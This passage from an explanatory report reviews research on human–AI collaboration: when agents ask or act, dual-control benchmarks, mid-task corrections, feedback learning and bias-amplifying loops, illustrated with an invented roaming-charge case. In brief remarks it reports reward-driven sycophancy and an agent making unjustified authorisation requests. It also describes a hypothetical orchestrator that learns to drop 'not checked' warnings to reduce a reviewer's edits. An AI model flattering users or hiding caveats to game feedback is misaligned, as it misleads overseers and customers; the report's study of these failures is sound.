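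They also did not always ask for permission sensibly. On coding tasks at A3, GPT-4.1's questions about missing information scored 0.99 out of 1 for quality, but its requests for authorisation scored 0.15 for whether they were justified. Most of those requests were apparently for trivial steps. GPT-4.1 was also the judge, and the scores exclude runs with no such requests. Still, a model can be good at asking for missing information and poor at judging which actions need approval, so a designer should test the two separately.

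In A4, the simulated person also volunteers prepared information. Wu and colleagues tested it only with GPT-4.1, on 115 coding tasks and 30 research tasks. Across both sets, 27 tasks that had failed at A3 succeeded at A4, while 13 that had succeeded failed. The success rate rose from 52.2% to 63.5% in coding and from 66.7% to 70.0% in research. The research gain could easily be chance, since eight tasks went from failure to success and seven went the other way.

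A language model reviewed the 13 broken tasks and attributed seven to information that came too early and six to information that was redundant or distracting. It found no case in which the information was misleading. Even correct and relevant input can therefore do harm at the wrong moment, and $c$ should include that risk as well as the person's time. The 27 rescues, however, suggest that GPT-4.1 often hadn't asked for something it needed. Letting people speak up unasked helps compensate when an agent overestimates $p$.

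Asking more questions didn't reliably lead to better service. Wu and colleagues gave their simulated telecom customers three personalities, including a frustrated novice and a confident power user. The average number of clarification questions differed by about two per task between personalities, but the success rate differed by only 2.6 points. These results, too, come from older models and simulated people.

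### Does the AI know when the person is better placed?

Li and colleagues tested newer models on a narrower version of this problem in October 2026. A language model and a person each controlled a figure in the same five-by-five grid maze, and the team won when either figure reached the exit. Only one figure could move per turn. The model chose whether to move its own figure or give the move to the person, with or without a suggested direction. It could see the whole maze, while the person saw only the area around their own figure.

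The researchers changed who had the advantage by moving the starting positions. Either one route took five moves and the other seven, or both took five. The model had to work out these distances from a written list of connections.

Each model also attempted 50 mazes alone. GPT-5.6 Sol and Command A+ finished all of them, Qwen 3.8 27B finished 98%, and the older Command R finished 22%. These solo results matter for interpreting the shared games, where a model may involve a person either because she has the better route or because it can't find one itself.

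| Model | Involved the person when the AI's route was shorter | When the routes were equal | When the person's route was shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% | 0% | 82.5% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0% | 0% | 82.5% |
| Command A+ | 5% | 2.5% | 77.5% |
| Command R | 30% | 55% | 42.5% |

On the first move of each game, Command R involved the person most often, averaging 42.5% over the three starting conditions, compared with 27.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Command R's choices had little to do with who was closer, so its higher average doesn't show that it was the better partner. The three capable models mostly gave the move to the person when it helped, but they still missed the better option about one time in five.

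The four human players were co-authors of the paper, which makes the results of whole games hard to generalise. This affects the first-move figures less, because the model chose its first move before the person had done anything. Those figures are still limited, because each condition used the same ten mazes for all four players, so its 40 first moves are four repetitions of ten starting positions.

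The maze also leaves out the hardest part of Ana's case, where the orchestrator has to recognise that she knows something it doesn't and that her first answer might be wrong. In the maze, the model knew the whole map and always suggested a direction when it gave the person the first move, so it mainly used the person's figure to carry out moves. The study shows that some current models can compare two visible routes and divide the work accordingly, but it doesn't show whether they can judge the value of information they have never seen.

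### Do people and AI beat the better of the two?

Even a well-timed question is worth asking only if the person and the AI together do better than the better of the two would alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) covers 106 experiments from 74 papers published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well the person alone, the AI alone and the two together performed, giving 370 comparisons.

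Vaccaro and colleagues combined the studies' results using Hedges' $g$, which expresses a difference in performance in standard deviations, with a correction for small samples. People with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64, but worse than whichever of the two did better alone, by 0.23 (95% interval 0.07 to 0.39). On average, choosing the stronger party and leaving it to work alone would have given better results than combining the two.

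The average covers different situations. Combining people with AI produced a gain of 0.46 when the person alone was better than the AI, and a loss of 0.54 when the AI alone was better. One set of experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues describe used the same design for several tasks. In identifying birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%.

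Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. In more than 95% of the systems they studied, a person saw the AI's output and then made the final decision, so the person divided the work case by case. People who were poor at spotting fake reviews were presumably also poor at spotting the AI's mistakes. Under the ask-or-act rule, the AI divides the work instead. Only three of the experiments assigned separate parts of the task to people and AI in advance. Their average gain was 0.22, but the estimate is far too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

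The type of task mattered too. Combinations lost 0.27 when people chose among fixed options and gained 0.19 when they created something open-ended, such as text or an image. The estimated gain came from only 34 comparisons and was compatible with no effect. Most of the AI systems were older and more specialised than today's language models. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on supervising advanced AI, notes that the overall loss disappeared when Vaccaro and colleagues looked only at studies from 2022 and 2023.

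In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) argue that the experiments gave people little chance to learn when to trust the AI. They re-examined the same 74 studies and found that a typical one had a single session, no practice and no information about which answers had been correct. Only ten studies included that information, and these tended to show a small gain, while the others tended to show a loss. The difference was 0.34, with an interval from −0.01 to 0.69.

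The pattern was stronger when the AI also explained its answers. Explanations without outcome information were associated with a clear loss of 0.31, while explanations with it were associated with a gain of 0.30, although the estimate of the gain was uncertain. An explanation can make a wrong answer more convincing, so it seems plausible that people need to find out how often the explanations are right. But none of the studies randomly assigned people to receive outcome information or not, so something else about the ten studies could account for the difference. If Berger and colleagues are right, the company partly controls Ben's $q$ and might raise it by telling him which of his past approvals were mistakes.

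The loss also appears in studies of newer AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis in October 2026 using only studies of generative AI, few of which were in the first analysis. Across 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers, people with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53. Only 171 of the comparisons also had results for the AI alone. In those, people with AI did worse than the better of the two working alone by 0.35, or by 0.20 when eight outlying experiments out of 54 were removed.

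This time, dividing the work into separate parts for people and AI was associated with better results, compared with the stronger of the two working alone. That fits the invented figures for Ben's price list exceptions. But Vaccaro and colleagues tested many features of the studies without correcting for the number of tests, and they present the finding as something for future experiments to check. AI agents also did nearly all the searching, reading and data extraction for the update. A second AI model agreed with 83% of a sample of the decisions about which papers to include, and the researchers' own checks were small. The update is useful evidence that the problem did not go away with generative AI, but its exact figures deserve some caution.

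These findings are consistent with the gains in HAS-Bench, because Wu and colleagues compared the partnership with the AI alone and never measured what the person could do alone. Adding a person improved on the AI's results, but the partnership may not have done better than the person would have alone.

The comparison with the better party working alone hardly applies to Ana, because neither she nor the orchestrator could work through every possible cause without the other. Vaccaro and colleagues excluded such tasks in 2024 because their method needed a score for each party working alone. Ben's role is much closer to the experiments they included. He receives a recommendation from an AI and makes the final decision. If the orchestrator is already better than he is at judging who needs a roaming pack, his involvement could easily make the decisions worse. The company may still want a person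 to consent to charges, but it shouldn't expect that alone to improve decisions.

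## Coordinating when people and AI can both change the task

Ana controls her phone's settings, and the orchestrator can have her account changed. Barres and colleagues call this arrangement dual control. In the airline and retail exercises of *τ²-Bench*, by contrast, the simulated customer can only talk and the AI agent makes every change, so the agent can work out the state of the records from its own tool calls. Under dual control, the agent also has to keep track of what someone else is doing.

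### Why sharing control is harder than sharing information

Suppose, in a variation on Ana's case, that roaming has two switches, one on her phone and another on her line that only the company can change. Both are off. Ana turns on the switch on her phone, sees no difference and turns it off again. A minute later the orchestrator gets roaming enabled on her line and asks her to open a web page, which doesn't load. Each change was correct, but neither worked because the two switches were never on at the same time. The orchestrator might reasonably conclude that roaming isn't the problem.

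Some of Ana's reports, such as which country she is in, will stay true for the whole conversation, but a report about a switch stays true only until someone flips it. The orchestrator therefore depends on statements that may have been wrong from the start or become outdated, and it can't tell which from the chat. Ana, in turn, can't see her account, so she has to trust the orchestrator when it says it has updated her line.

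### The formal model

The Markov decision process that Scerri and colleagues used for rescheduling meetings assumes, in its basic form, a single decision-maker that can see which situation it is in. In a *partially observable* process, the decision-maker gets only clues about the situation, such as a customer's description of her phone. A *decentralised* process has several decision-makers, each with their own clues and actions, working towards one shared score. A process with both features is called a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP.

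Barres and colleagues write their version as

$$(\mathcal{S}, \{\mathcal{A}_i\}, \{\mathcal{O}_i\}, \mathcal{T}, \mathcal{R}, \mathcal{U}, \mathcal{M}), \qquad i \in \{\text{agent}, \text{user}\}.$$

Here is what each symbol would stand for in Ana's case, which is invented.

| Symbol | Meaning | In Ana's case |
|---|---|---|
| $\mathcal{S}$ | Possible states of the whole task | Her account, her phone and everything that has happened so far |
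| $\mathcal{A}_i$ | Actions open to participant $i$ | The AI side can change the account; Ana can flip a switch; both can send messages |
| $\mathcal{O}_i$ | What participant $i$ can observe | Account records and Ana's messages; the phone's screen and the orchestrator's messages |
| $\mathcal{T}$ | How an action changes the state, and what each side then observes | Ana turns on roaming: the phone changes, and only she sees it |
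| $\mathcal{R}$ | The shared score, from 0 to 1 | 1 if mobile data works at the end |
| $\mathcal{U}$ | Instructions | Company policy for the AI, and a script for the customer if a language model plays her |
| $\mathcal{M}$ | Possible messages | Anything either side can type |

The state has three parts,

$$\mathcal{S} = \mathcal{S}_{\text{account}} \otimes \mathcal{S}_{\text{phone}} \otimes \mathcal{S}_{\text{history}},$$

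and Ana's mistake involves the second and third. When she writes that roaming is on, her message goes into the history and the orchestrator observes it. Nothing happens to the phone, where roaming is still off. The orchestrator then has to choose its next action from the observations it has received:

$$a_{\text{agent}}^{t+1} = \pi\left(o_{\text{agent}}^1, \dots, o_{\text{agent}}^t\right),$$

where $\pi$ is its rule for choosing. The real position of the switch does not appear on the right-hand side. It can affect the orchestrator's choice only through something that Ana sends.

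The orchestrator can still estimate how likely a report is to be wrong. Suppose that 60% of customers who land abroad without data have roaming off, that one in five of those says it is on, and that everyone who has it on reports this correctly. After Ana says that it is on, the chance that it is actually off is

$$P(\text{off} \mid \text{says on}) = \frac{0.6 \times 0.2}{0.6 \times 0.2 + 0.4 \times 1} \approx 23\%.$$

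Asking her the same question again would barely change the 23% chance that her roaming is off, because she would probably look at the same wrong switch. A screenshot depends much less on how she reads the menu. If only one in 50 customers with roaming off would send a screenshot that seems to show it on, regardless of what they had said before, getting one from her would lower that chance to about 0.6%.

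The model has a single score, so it works best when both sides want the same result. A score based only on whether Ana's data works would not show whether she had to pay for it. Barres and colleagues also allow only one side to act per turn, but a real customer can change a setting while the AI agent is composing its next message.

### Common ground

Ana and the orchestrator can have the same information and still lack common ground. If the orchestrator tells her that it has enabled roaming on her line, it has no confirmation that she has read the message. It might repeat itself or wait for a reply that she doesn't realise it needs. A short reply from her would be enough to confirm that she has read it.

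Designers of human-machine teams often say that coordination requires observability, predictability and directability. Participants need to see enough of one another's situation and actions, anticipate what the others will do next, and be able to change it. The orchestrator had poor observability because it never saw the phone. Predictability was poor for Ana because she didn't know that her answer about a switch would lead to a €40 charge. She might have looked more carefully if the orchestrator had told her. She also had little directability, since ordinary chat gave her no reliable way to halt the purchase.

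Predictability was the main problem in an older line of research. In 2019, Carroll and colleagues introduced Overcooked-AI, a simplified version of a video game in which two cooks share a kitchen. AI agents that had trained with copies of themselves coordinated poorly with people. An agent can do very well with its copy by relying on habits they share, such as always passing on the same side, but a person doesn't know those habits. Unlike language models, these agents could not explain themselves in words. The result still matters for testing, because an AI agent's score with a partner built from the same model may overstate how well it will do with Ana.

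### A test in which the customer has tools

In the telecom exercise of *τ²-Bench*, which Barres and colleagues presented at the ICML machine learning conference in 2026, the simulated customer uses her phone tools only when the agent asks her to do something. The tools return what a person would see on the screen. Barres and colleagues kept her from planning a repair by herself so that she would need the agent's help.

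The researchers built each task from small faults. Each fault has functions that cause it, such as turning on airplane mode, functions that repair it, and assertions that must be true after the repair, such as that the phone has service. A program combined faults from 15 groups into 2,285 tasks and confirmed that each task stayed unsolved until every repair was done. They used 114 of these tasks, covering lost service, mobile data that didn't work, and picture messages that wouldn't send.

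Only the assertions determine whether the AI agent passes, so it can't pass by sounding helpful or declaring the problem solved. A run like Ana's would fail because her data was still off. But an agent that sold her the €40 pack and then got her to flip the switch could pass, unless one of the assertions covered her bill.

An AI agent can fail such a task because it doesn't work out the solution or because it can't get the customer to carry it out. Barres and colleagues ran the tasks under three conditions to separate these causes.

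| Condition | Who operates the phone | What the AI agent receives |
|---|---|---|
| Default | The simulated customer | The company's policy and whatever the customer tells it |
| No-User | The AI agent | The policy, and a ticket with the problem and the criteria for success |
| Oracle Plan | The simulated customer | The full sequence of actions that solves the task, for both sides |

GPT-4.1 solved 34% of the tasks in the default condition, 18 percentage points below its result when it controlled everything. The equivalent drop for o4-mini was 25 points. Both models did better with the full plan than in the default condition, and o4-mini gained more. It evidently failed many tasks in the default condition because it hadn't found the solution while talking to the customer.

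The 18- and 25-point differences between the No-User and default conditions, often the headline result, reflect more than the difficulty of guiding someone. In the No-User condition, the agent also got a written summary of the problem and knew what would count as success, whereas in the default condition it had to find out from the customer. Occasional mistakes by the simulated customer also lower the default score. It is probably fair to attribute the whole difference to working through another person, as long as that includes having to find out what is wrong.

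Long tasks were hard in either case. Default scores were close to zero once a task needed more than seven actions, and the advantage of controlling everything shrank from 30–40 points on short tasks to less than 20. The agents also generally did better when the customer was a patient office administrator than when the customer was an anxious retired librarian who volunteered nothing. When Barres and colleagues gave the customer no character, the agents did about as badly as with the librarian, or worse.

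A more detailed policy, with step-by-step workflows, slightly improved results in the default and No-User conditions but worsened them when the agent already had the plan. Barres and colleagues suspect that two sets of instructions confused the models, which is plausible but untested. Even so, Ana's phone company should be careful about adding a troubleshooting script to an orchestrator that already has a good diagnosis.

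### What newer models score

These were 2025 models, and newer ones solve almost all of the telecom tasks. On Artificial Analysis' *τ²-Bench Telecom Benchmark*, a leaderboard for which the company runs the tests itself, the highest score in late November 2026 was 99.1%, for both JT-35B-Flash and GLM-5.2. The set-up may differ from the original, so the comparison with GPT-4.1's 34% is rough. But a model that scores 99.1% when working through a customer could gain less than one percentage point by controlling the phone itself, so the coordination gap has practically closed for these models and this simulated customer.

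That doesn't mean it has closed for Ana. The simulated customer reads the phone through functions that return the correct value, while Ana looked at the wrong switch. The tasks have also been public since 2025, so developers could have trained models on similar ones. Barres and colleagues pointed out that their test doesn't explicitly model how an expert has to work out a novice's understanding of the problem, which is where Ana's case went wrong.

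Sierra, the company where Barres and colleagues developed the test, has since released τ³-Bench, which corrects some of the older tasks and adds a banking exercise and voice tests. Shi, Zytek and colleagues (2026) describe the banking exercise in *τ-Knowledge* and, like the earlier test, model it as a Dec-POMDP. The AI agent has to search 698 internal documents for the rules and many of its own tools. A task requires an average of 18.6 of these documents and 9.5 tool calls, and in some tasks the customer also has to act.

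The customer's situation can change partway through. In one example, the agent freezes a customer's three lost debit cards, and the customer then reveals that one was in a jacket pocket. Shi and colleagues also found that when a request was vague, some models settled on an early guess instead of asking or searching more precisely. The orchestrator made a similar mistake when it started looking for a fix on Ana's account.

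The best model in their study, GPT-5.2, solved 25.5% of the banking tasks. No model solved more than 13.4% of them in all four attempts. On Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark*, the leading scores at the start of December 2026 were 51.3% for Qwen3.8 Max, 50.7% for Grok 4.6 and 50.5% for Muse Spark 1.3. Part of the rise may come from a change in grading, since Artificial Analysis (2026) moved in August to a new version that fixed errors in how the grader treated runs that went off course and then recovered.

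Much of the difficulty lies in applying complicated bank rules, so the drop from 99% to 51% should not be read as a coordination problem. Even when Shi and colleagues gave the models exactly the documents they needed, the best score was only 39.7%. No one has published a comparison for this exercise like the one between the default and No-User conditions.

The voice tests have more to do with common ground. According to Barres and colleagues' company, text models that don't reason at length before answering solved about 54% of tasks. Voice agents from three providers solved between 31% and 51% with clean audio, and between 26% and 38% with background noise, interruptions and a poor connection. In some failures, the customer said "yes" to confirm a cancellation and had good reason to think they had agreed, but noise drowned out the answer and the agent kept asking.

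### When the person changes the task midway

The customers in these tests mostly wait for the AI agent to speak. In Collaborative Gym, a framework by Shao and colleagues, people and AI agents can communicate and act without taking turns while they plan a trip, analyse a table or write a literature review. *When Users Change Their Mind* (Zou, Miao and colleagues, 2026) describes this framework as part of a shift towards people who steer the work on their own initiative. The paper's test, InterruptBench, measures what happens when a user changes her request while an AI agent is working through a website.

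The researchers took 165 web tasks, such as finding a product in a shop or a route on a map, and had a language model split each request into an opening message and a later update. In the update, the user might add a requirement, correct a mistake or withdraw a condition. It arrived after about 60% of the number of actions the agent had needed for the opening request alone. They checked by hand that every task required the update.

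Zou and colleagues then measured the share of tasks that the agent completed within $k$ actions of the correction:

$$SR(k) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{I}[\tau_i \le k],$$

where $N$ is the number of tasks, $\tau_i$ is the number of further actions until task $i$ succeeded, and $\mathbb{I}$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. A steep curve means that the agent recovers quickly.

After a requirement was added, Claude Opus 4.5 completed about half the tasks within ten actions, but only 55% within 30. The other five models ended between 23% and 44%. Completion rates for all six levelled off after roughly ten actions, so an agent that hadn't adapted by then seldom did so later. For Ana's company, that would be a reason to bring in a person after a few failed steps.

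Interruptions rarely ruined work that would otherwise have succeeded. Depending on the model, this happened in one to five of the 165 tasks with an added requirement. Some models found it harder to handle several corrections in a row. DeepSeek-V3.1's success rate rose from 12.1% with one piece of necessary information to 21.2% with two, then slipped to 20.6% with three. Claude Opus 4.5 kept improving, from 21.2% with one to 41.8% with three.

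These gains don't show that interruption itself helps an agent, because each message contained information the agent needed and the comparison runs never received it. The study also had no runs in which the agent got the whole request at the start, so we can't tell how many of the remaining failures came from the late correction and how many from the difficulty of the task. The models date from 2025. *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?* (2025) tests a related case, in which the task changes while a model is still reasoning about a mathematics or programming problem. Zou and colleagues report that the paper found severe drops in performance.

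In one of their examples, a user asks whether it is quicker to walk or drive to a university, and the agent enters a starting point and requests directions. The user then says she is starting from Randyland, an attraction in Pittsburgh. In the failed run, the agent acknowledges the message but leaves the old starting point in the form, so its answer describes the wrong journey. In the successful run, it replaces the starting point and has the site recalculate the route before answering.

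The failed agent had responded to the change in the conversation but had not changed anything outside it. Ana's orchestrator could make the same mistake. If she wrote that she had looked at the wrong switch, it could apologise but leave the request for the €40 pack waiting with Ben. InterruptBench is easier than her case in one respect, because the user always announces the change and nobody edits the form without telling the agent.

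### People and AI agents on one canvas

Most of these results come from simulated people, but Ju and Aral (2025), in *Collaborating with AI Agents*, had 2,234 real participants make advertisements for a think tank's annual report in a shared workspace. They randomly paired 1,258 participants with an AI agent and the other 976 with another person, and nobody learned which kind of partner they had until the end. For 40 minutes, both partners could chat, rewrite the text, choose pictures and generate new ones. The AI agent, which ran on a 2024 version of GPT-4o, could do everything a person could except submit an ad.

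People with an AI partner sent 56% more messages than people with a human partner and made 73% fewer edits to the text themselves. They gave more instructions, and a larger share of their messages concerned the task, while a smaller share was social or emotional. The AI produced 58% of the text, whereas each partner in a human pair produces 50% on average, by definition.

People paired with an AI agent also seem to have learned what to delegate. The agent's share of the writing rose by 6.6 percentage points in the minutes around a favourable comment on its work. Similar comments in human pairs had no significant effect.

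People with an AI partner submitted 50% more ads each than people in human pairs, roughly 5.8 compared with 3.8. A human pair still produced more in total than one person with an AI agent, about 7.7 ads to 5.8, so the AI agent replaced only part of a second worker. Raters scored the text from human-AI teams 0.32 points higher on a seven-point scale and the images 0.14 points lower. The human-AI teams' texts were also more alike.

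Ju and Aral then ran about 2,000 of the ads on the social network X, where they received 4.9 million impressions and 7,546 clicks. The two kinds of team did not differ detectably in click-through rate, cost per click or how long people read the report afterwards. Ads with better text got slightly more clicks. Ju and Aral infer that the AI agent's help with the text had a small benefit that does not show up in the overall comparison, but this inference depends on a statistical model of how text and image quality affect clicks.

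Random assignment makes the differences between the two kinds of team credible but doesn't explain them. Human-AI teams whose messages stuck to the task made better ads, while human pairs who had more social conversation made more ads. But people chose how to talk, and those who gave clear instructions may simply have been better at the job. The experiment also had no group of people working alone, so it can't show whether a team does better than its better member would alone.

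For Ana's case, the workspace matters as much as the scores. Both partners shared control and saw the same text, and the software sent the AI agent a new screenshot whenever the image changed. Hardly anything was hidden, so a partner could notice a bad edit and reverse it, and neither had to rely on a description. The result is therefore encouraging for shared documents but much less informative about a phone that only one side can see.

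### Repairing a false belief

If the orchestrator can't see Ana's phone, it can still avoid acting on an unchecked report by following the four steps below. The dialogue and results are invented, like the rest of her case.

1. **State the belief.** The orchestrator writes that it is assuming data roaming is on, because Ana said so, and that the next step would then be to look for a paid pack. She can now correct the assumption, and she knows that money depends on it.
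2. **Ask for an observable check.** It asks for a screenshot of the page where the words "data roaming" appear. A useful check has to come out differently if the belief is false, and it shouldn't repeat the step that may have gone wrong. The screenshot shows that roaming is off.
3. **Confirm the new state.** Ana turns roaming on. The orchestrator then asks her to switch off the wifi, load a map and report what happened. The chat itself runs over the airport's wifi, so it first tells her to switch the wifi back on afterwards. Testing the data connection is better than asking about the switch again, because there could be a second fault.
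4. **Act.** The map loads, so the orchestrator proposes no purchase and withdraws any request that is waiting for Ben. If the map had not loaded, it would have asked the database agent to check her line and the terms of her plan before suggesting a pack.

The order matters because each step depends on the result of the previous one. The successful agent in the Randyland example followed a similar order. It dropped its old assumption, changed the form and waited for the new route before answering. That is one example, and nobody has measured how much the full procedure would help real customers.

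The ask-or-act rule also applies to these checks. With the invented figures above, acting on Ana's word alone would have a 23% chance of wasting €40, an average loss of about €9.20. After a screenshot that seemed to show roaming on, the average loss would fall to about €0.24. A check that takes Ana half a minute is clearly worthwhile before a purchase, but not before a lookup.

A confirmed state also goes out of date. If a purchase did need Ben's consent and he took half an hour to give it, the orchestrator should ask Ana whether her data is still down before the database agent adds the charge.

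## Using human feedback and controlling feedback loops

Once Ana realises that she looked at the wrong switch, she can tell the orchestrator. The next day she can complain about the €40, and Ben can read her complaint and change what he approves. Feedback like this can repair a mistake, but a wrong correction can spoil good work, and an AI system that learns from people can amplify their errors and pass them back.

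### Four kinds of feedback

In their survey, Zou and colleagues sort feedback into four kinds. The examples here come from Ana's invented case.

| Kind | What the AI can learn | Cost to the person | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating: Ana gives the chat one star | Whether she was satisfied | Very little | It gives no reason, and people may prefer agreement to accuracy |
| Correction: Ben rewrites a diagnosis | The exact change he wanted | Reading and rewriting | The change may suit only this case |
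| Guidance: a manager tells the orchestrator to check a customer's plan before offering a pack | A rule for future cases | Working out a clear rule in advance | The rule may be wrong or too broad |
| Signal inferred from behaviour: Ana closes the chat | What she did | None | She may be satisfied, or she may have given up |

More specific feedback is usually more useful. In *Counterexamples as Feedback for Agent Self-Correction*, Badrinarayan and Parthasarathy (2026) had an AI agent write 30 search patterns from plain-English descriptions. It got 17% right at the first attempt. When it learned only that its pattern was wrong, it got 23% right within four turns, but when it also saw an example that the pattern handled wrongly, it got 90% right. A program supplied these examples and they were always correct, so a person's examples might help less. Still, "the status bar shows no data connection"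 gives the orchestrator more information than "it's still broken".

Another problem with ratings is that people tend to like an AI that agrees with them. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) explains how this affects training. Developers often train a reward model, a program that predicts which answers people will prefer, and then train the AI to score well on it. If raters prefer agreeable answers, the reward model learns to favour agreement. *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025) cites a developer that said its chatbot had become too agreeable because of a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

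A user's behaviour can look like approval even when the agent has made a mistake. In an example from *SkillEvo* (2026), a simulated customer asks whether a renewed mobile data package starts at once. The agent answers wrongly, and the customer asks two more questions based on that answer, then thanks the agent. If the company counted thanks as success, it would reinforce the error.

People often correct AI agents when they notice a mistake. *PersonaForge* (2026) counted phrases that signal an error and found them in 38.7% of sessions with several user turns. About 7,000 corrections concerned context that the AI had lost, and only 316 concerned information it had made up. The AI may rarely have made things up, but users also notice much more easily when it forgets what they said than when it misstates a rule they don't know.

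### How far a correction reaches

Suppose Ana writes that she was looking at the wrong switch. In the current run, the orchestrator should drop its diagnosis, and the effect of her remark can end with the chat. If the company also stores the remark in memory, perhaps as "this customer misreads her settings", it will affect her future chats. If the company uses the conversation in training, the remark can affect every customer, and nobody can delete it from the model the way they could delete a stored note.

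Feedback that is right for one run can lead to a bad general rule. Ana was right that she didn't need the pack, but if the company turns her complaint into "don't offer packs to travellers", the next customer may stay offline because her plan doesn't cover the country she is in. A rule to check the plan and the switch before offering a pack should improve the advice that customer gets.

### Learning preferences from edits

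People often edit AI-written text before they use it, and a system can learn from those edits without asking for anything extra. Gao, Taymanov and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits*, developed a framework for this called PRELUDE. In round $t$, the agent receives a context $x_t$, such as a document to summarise, and writes a response $y_t$. The user edits it into $y'_t$. The cost of the round is

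$$c_t = \Delta_{\text{edit}}(y_t, y'_t),$$

the smallest number of additions, deletions and replacements of tokens (short pieces of text) that turns the first version into the second. The agent aims to keep the total cost over all rounds low.

The algorithm they tested, CIPHER, leaves the language model unchanged and stores descriptions of what the user seems to want:

1. It finds the past contexts most similar to the new one.
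2. The model combines the preferences stored with them into one description, such as "brief, with bullet points".
3. The agent writes its response to fit that description.
4. If the user makes more than minor edits, the model proposes a preference that would explain them. Otherwise CIPHER keeps the description it used.
5. CIPHER stores the preference with the new context.

Gao and colleagues tested this on 200 rounds of summaries and 200 rounds of emails. GPT-4 played both the agent and the user. The simulated user's preferred style was different for each type of document, such as bullet points for encyclopedia articles, but the agent wasn't told the type.

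| Total edits, in tokens | Summaries | Emails |
|---|---|---|
| No learning | 48,269 | 31,103 |
| Best version of CIPHER | 32,974 | 8,391 |
| Agent given the true preferences | 6,573 | 1,851 |

Two simpler methods learned a single preference for all documents. They did better than no learning on emails, but on summaries they raised the total to between about 58,000 and 65,000 tokens, so there an overgeneralised preference was worse than none. Turning Ana's complaint into a rule for all travellers carries the same danger.

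PRELUDE assumes that a hidden preference explains every edit, but people also fix facts, make one-off exceptions and delete things in a hurry. Suppose Ben could edit the requests he receives, and he shortened one by cutting the words "not checked" after "roaming is on". The orchestrator might learn to leave out such warnings. Ben would then make fewer edits, which would count as an improvement even though his information had got worse.

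The tests with real people don't resolve this. Three people edited summaries to match preferences that the researchers had given them. They left 60% of CIPHER's summaries unchanged, compared with 77% of those by an agent that knew the preferences. But CIPHER has a clear practical advantage in storing preferences as ordinary text, which lets users read them and correct any that are wrong.

### One rating for many steps

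A one-star rating is less specific than an edit, which shows the words someone changed. Ana's rating covers a sensible question about roaming, an answer nobody checked, a search that missed the terms of her plan, a proposal and an approval. It doesn't show which of these caused the problem, and finding out requires a separate investigation.

Training on a single score per run has the same problem. One common method, GRPO, runs the same task several times and compares the scores. Run $i$ receives

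$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \mu}{\sigma + \epsilon},$$

where $R_i$ is its score, $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's scores, and $\epsilon$ is a small number that prevents division by zero. Every token the agent wrote in the run gets the same $A_i$. In a poor run, training therefore discourages the sensible question as much as the unchecked assumption. If all the runs fail equally, every $A_i$ is zero and the model learns nothing from them, even if one run asked exactly the right question.

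*InfoPO* (Kong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adds a reward for each turn. It compares how likely the model was to take its next action after reading the user's reply with how likely the same action would have been with the reply hidden. The reward is the logarithm of the ratio of the first probability to the second, averaged over the action's tokens. The paper reports results 14% to 16% better than GRPO-based methods.

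Suppose the orchestrator has an 80% chance of searching Ana's account after she says roaming is on, and a 20% chance without her answer. If the action were a single token, the question would receive a reward of $\ln(0.8/0.2) \approx 1.39$, even though her answer was false. Kong and colleagues prove that an agent needs a minimum amount of this information gain to identify a user's hidden goal reliably, but a false reply can also produce it. Their method also uses a score for the final outcome, and the error would have to show up there.

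### How a small bias can grow

Feedback becomes a loop when the person corrects the AI, the AI's output changes the person's judgement, and that judgement produces the next correction. A toy model shows how this can magnify an error. Let $b_t$ be the person's bias in round $t$. The AI learns from the person and magnifies the bias to $kb_t$. The person then moves a fraction $w$ of the way towards the AI:

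$$b_{t+1} = (1-w)b_t + wkb_t = [1 + w(k-1)]\,b_t.$$

In an invented example, Ben approves 3 percentage points too many roaming packs, and the company trains the orchestrator on his decisions. With $k = 1.5$, the orchestrator recommends 4.5 points too many. Ben moves 30% of the way from 3 to 4.5, so his bias rises to 3.45. Every later round also multiplies his bias by 1.15.

| Round | No check | A check removes 20% each round | Accurate AI ($k = 0$), no check |
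|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| 1 | 3.45 | 2.76 | 2.10 |
| 2 | 3.97 | 2.54 | 1.47 |
| 3 | 4.56 | 2.34 | 1.03 |
| 4 | 5.25 | 2.15 | 0.72 |
| 5 | 6.03 | 1.98 | 0.50 |

If the check removes a fraction $u$ of the bias each round, the bias shrinks only when

$$(1-u)[1 + w(k-1)] < 1.$$

With these values, $u$ has to exceed about 13%. A check that removed 10% would slow the growth but not stop it.

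The model leaves out a lot. Ben's bias can't grow forever, and $k$ and $w$ will probably change from round to round. An AI can also have its own bias and pass it to someone who had none, but in this model a bias of zero stays at zero.

### Experiments with a biased AI

*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) reports a series of experiments with 1,401 participants that tested the parts of this loop. In the first, 50 people each saw 100 groups of 12 faces, for half a second per group, and judged whether the average expression was more sad or more happy. Half the groups were more sad, but participants chose "more sad" 53% of the time, a bias of 3 percentage points. The researchers then trained an image-recognition program on these 5,000 judgements. It chose "more sad" for 65% of new groups, a bias of 15 points.

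The program showed almost no bias when trained on correct labels. It showed a 3-point bias when trained on correct labels with a 3-point bias added, but it always chose "more sad" when trained on random labels with the same bias. If the faces barely predict the labels, the program does best by choosing the more common label. In terms of the toy model, $k$ depends on how consistent the feedback is. The orchestrator could magnify Ben's bias much more if his approvals are rushed and erratic than if they are careful.

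Another 50 people first did the task alone and chose "more sad" 49.9% of the time. For each of the next 300 groups, they gave their own judgement, saw the biased program's answer and could then change theirs. When the program disagreed with them, they switched 33% of the time. Their initial judgements, made before they saw the program's answer, also changed, from 51% "more sad" in the first of six blocks to 61% in the last.

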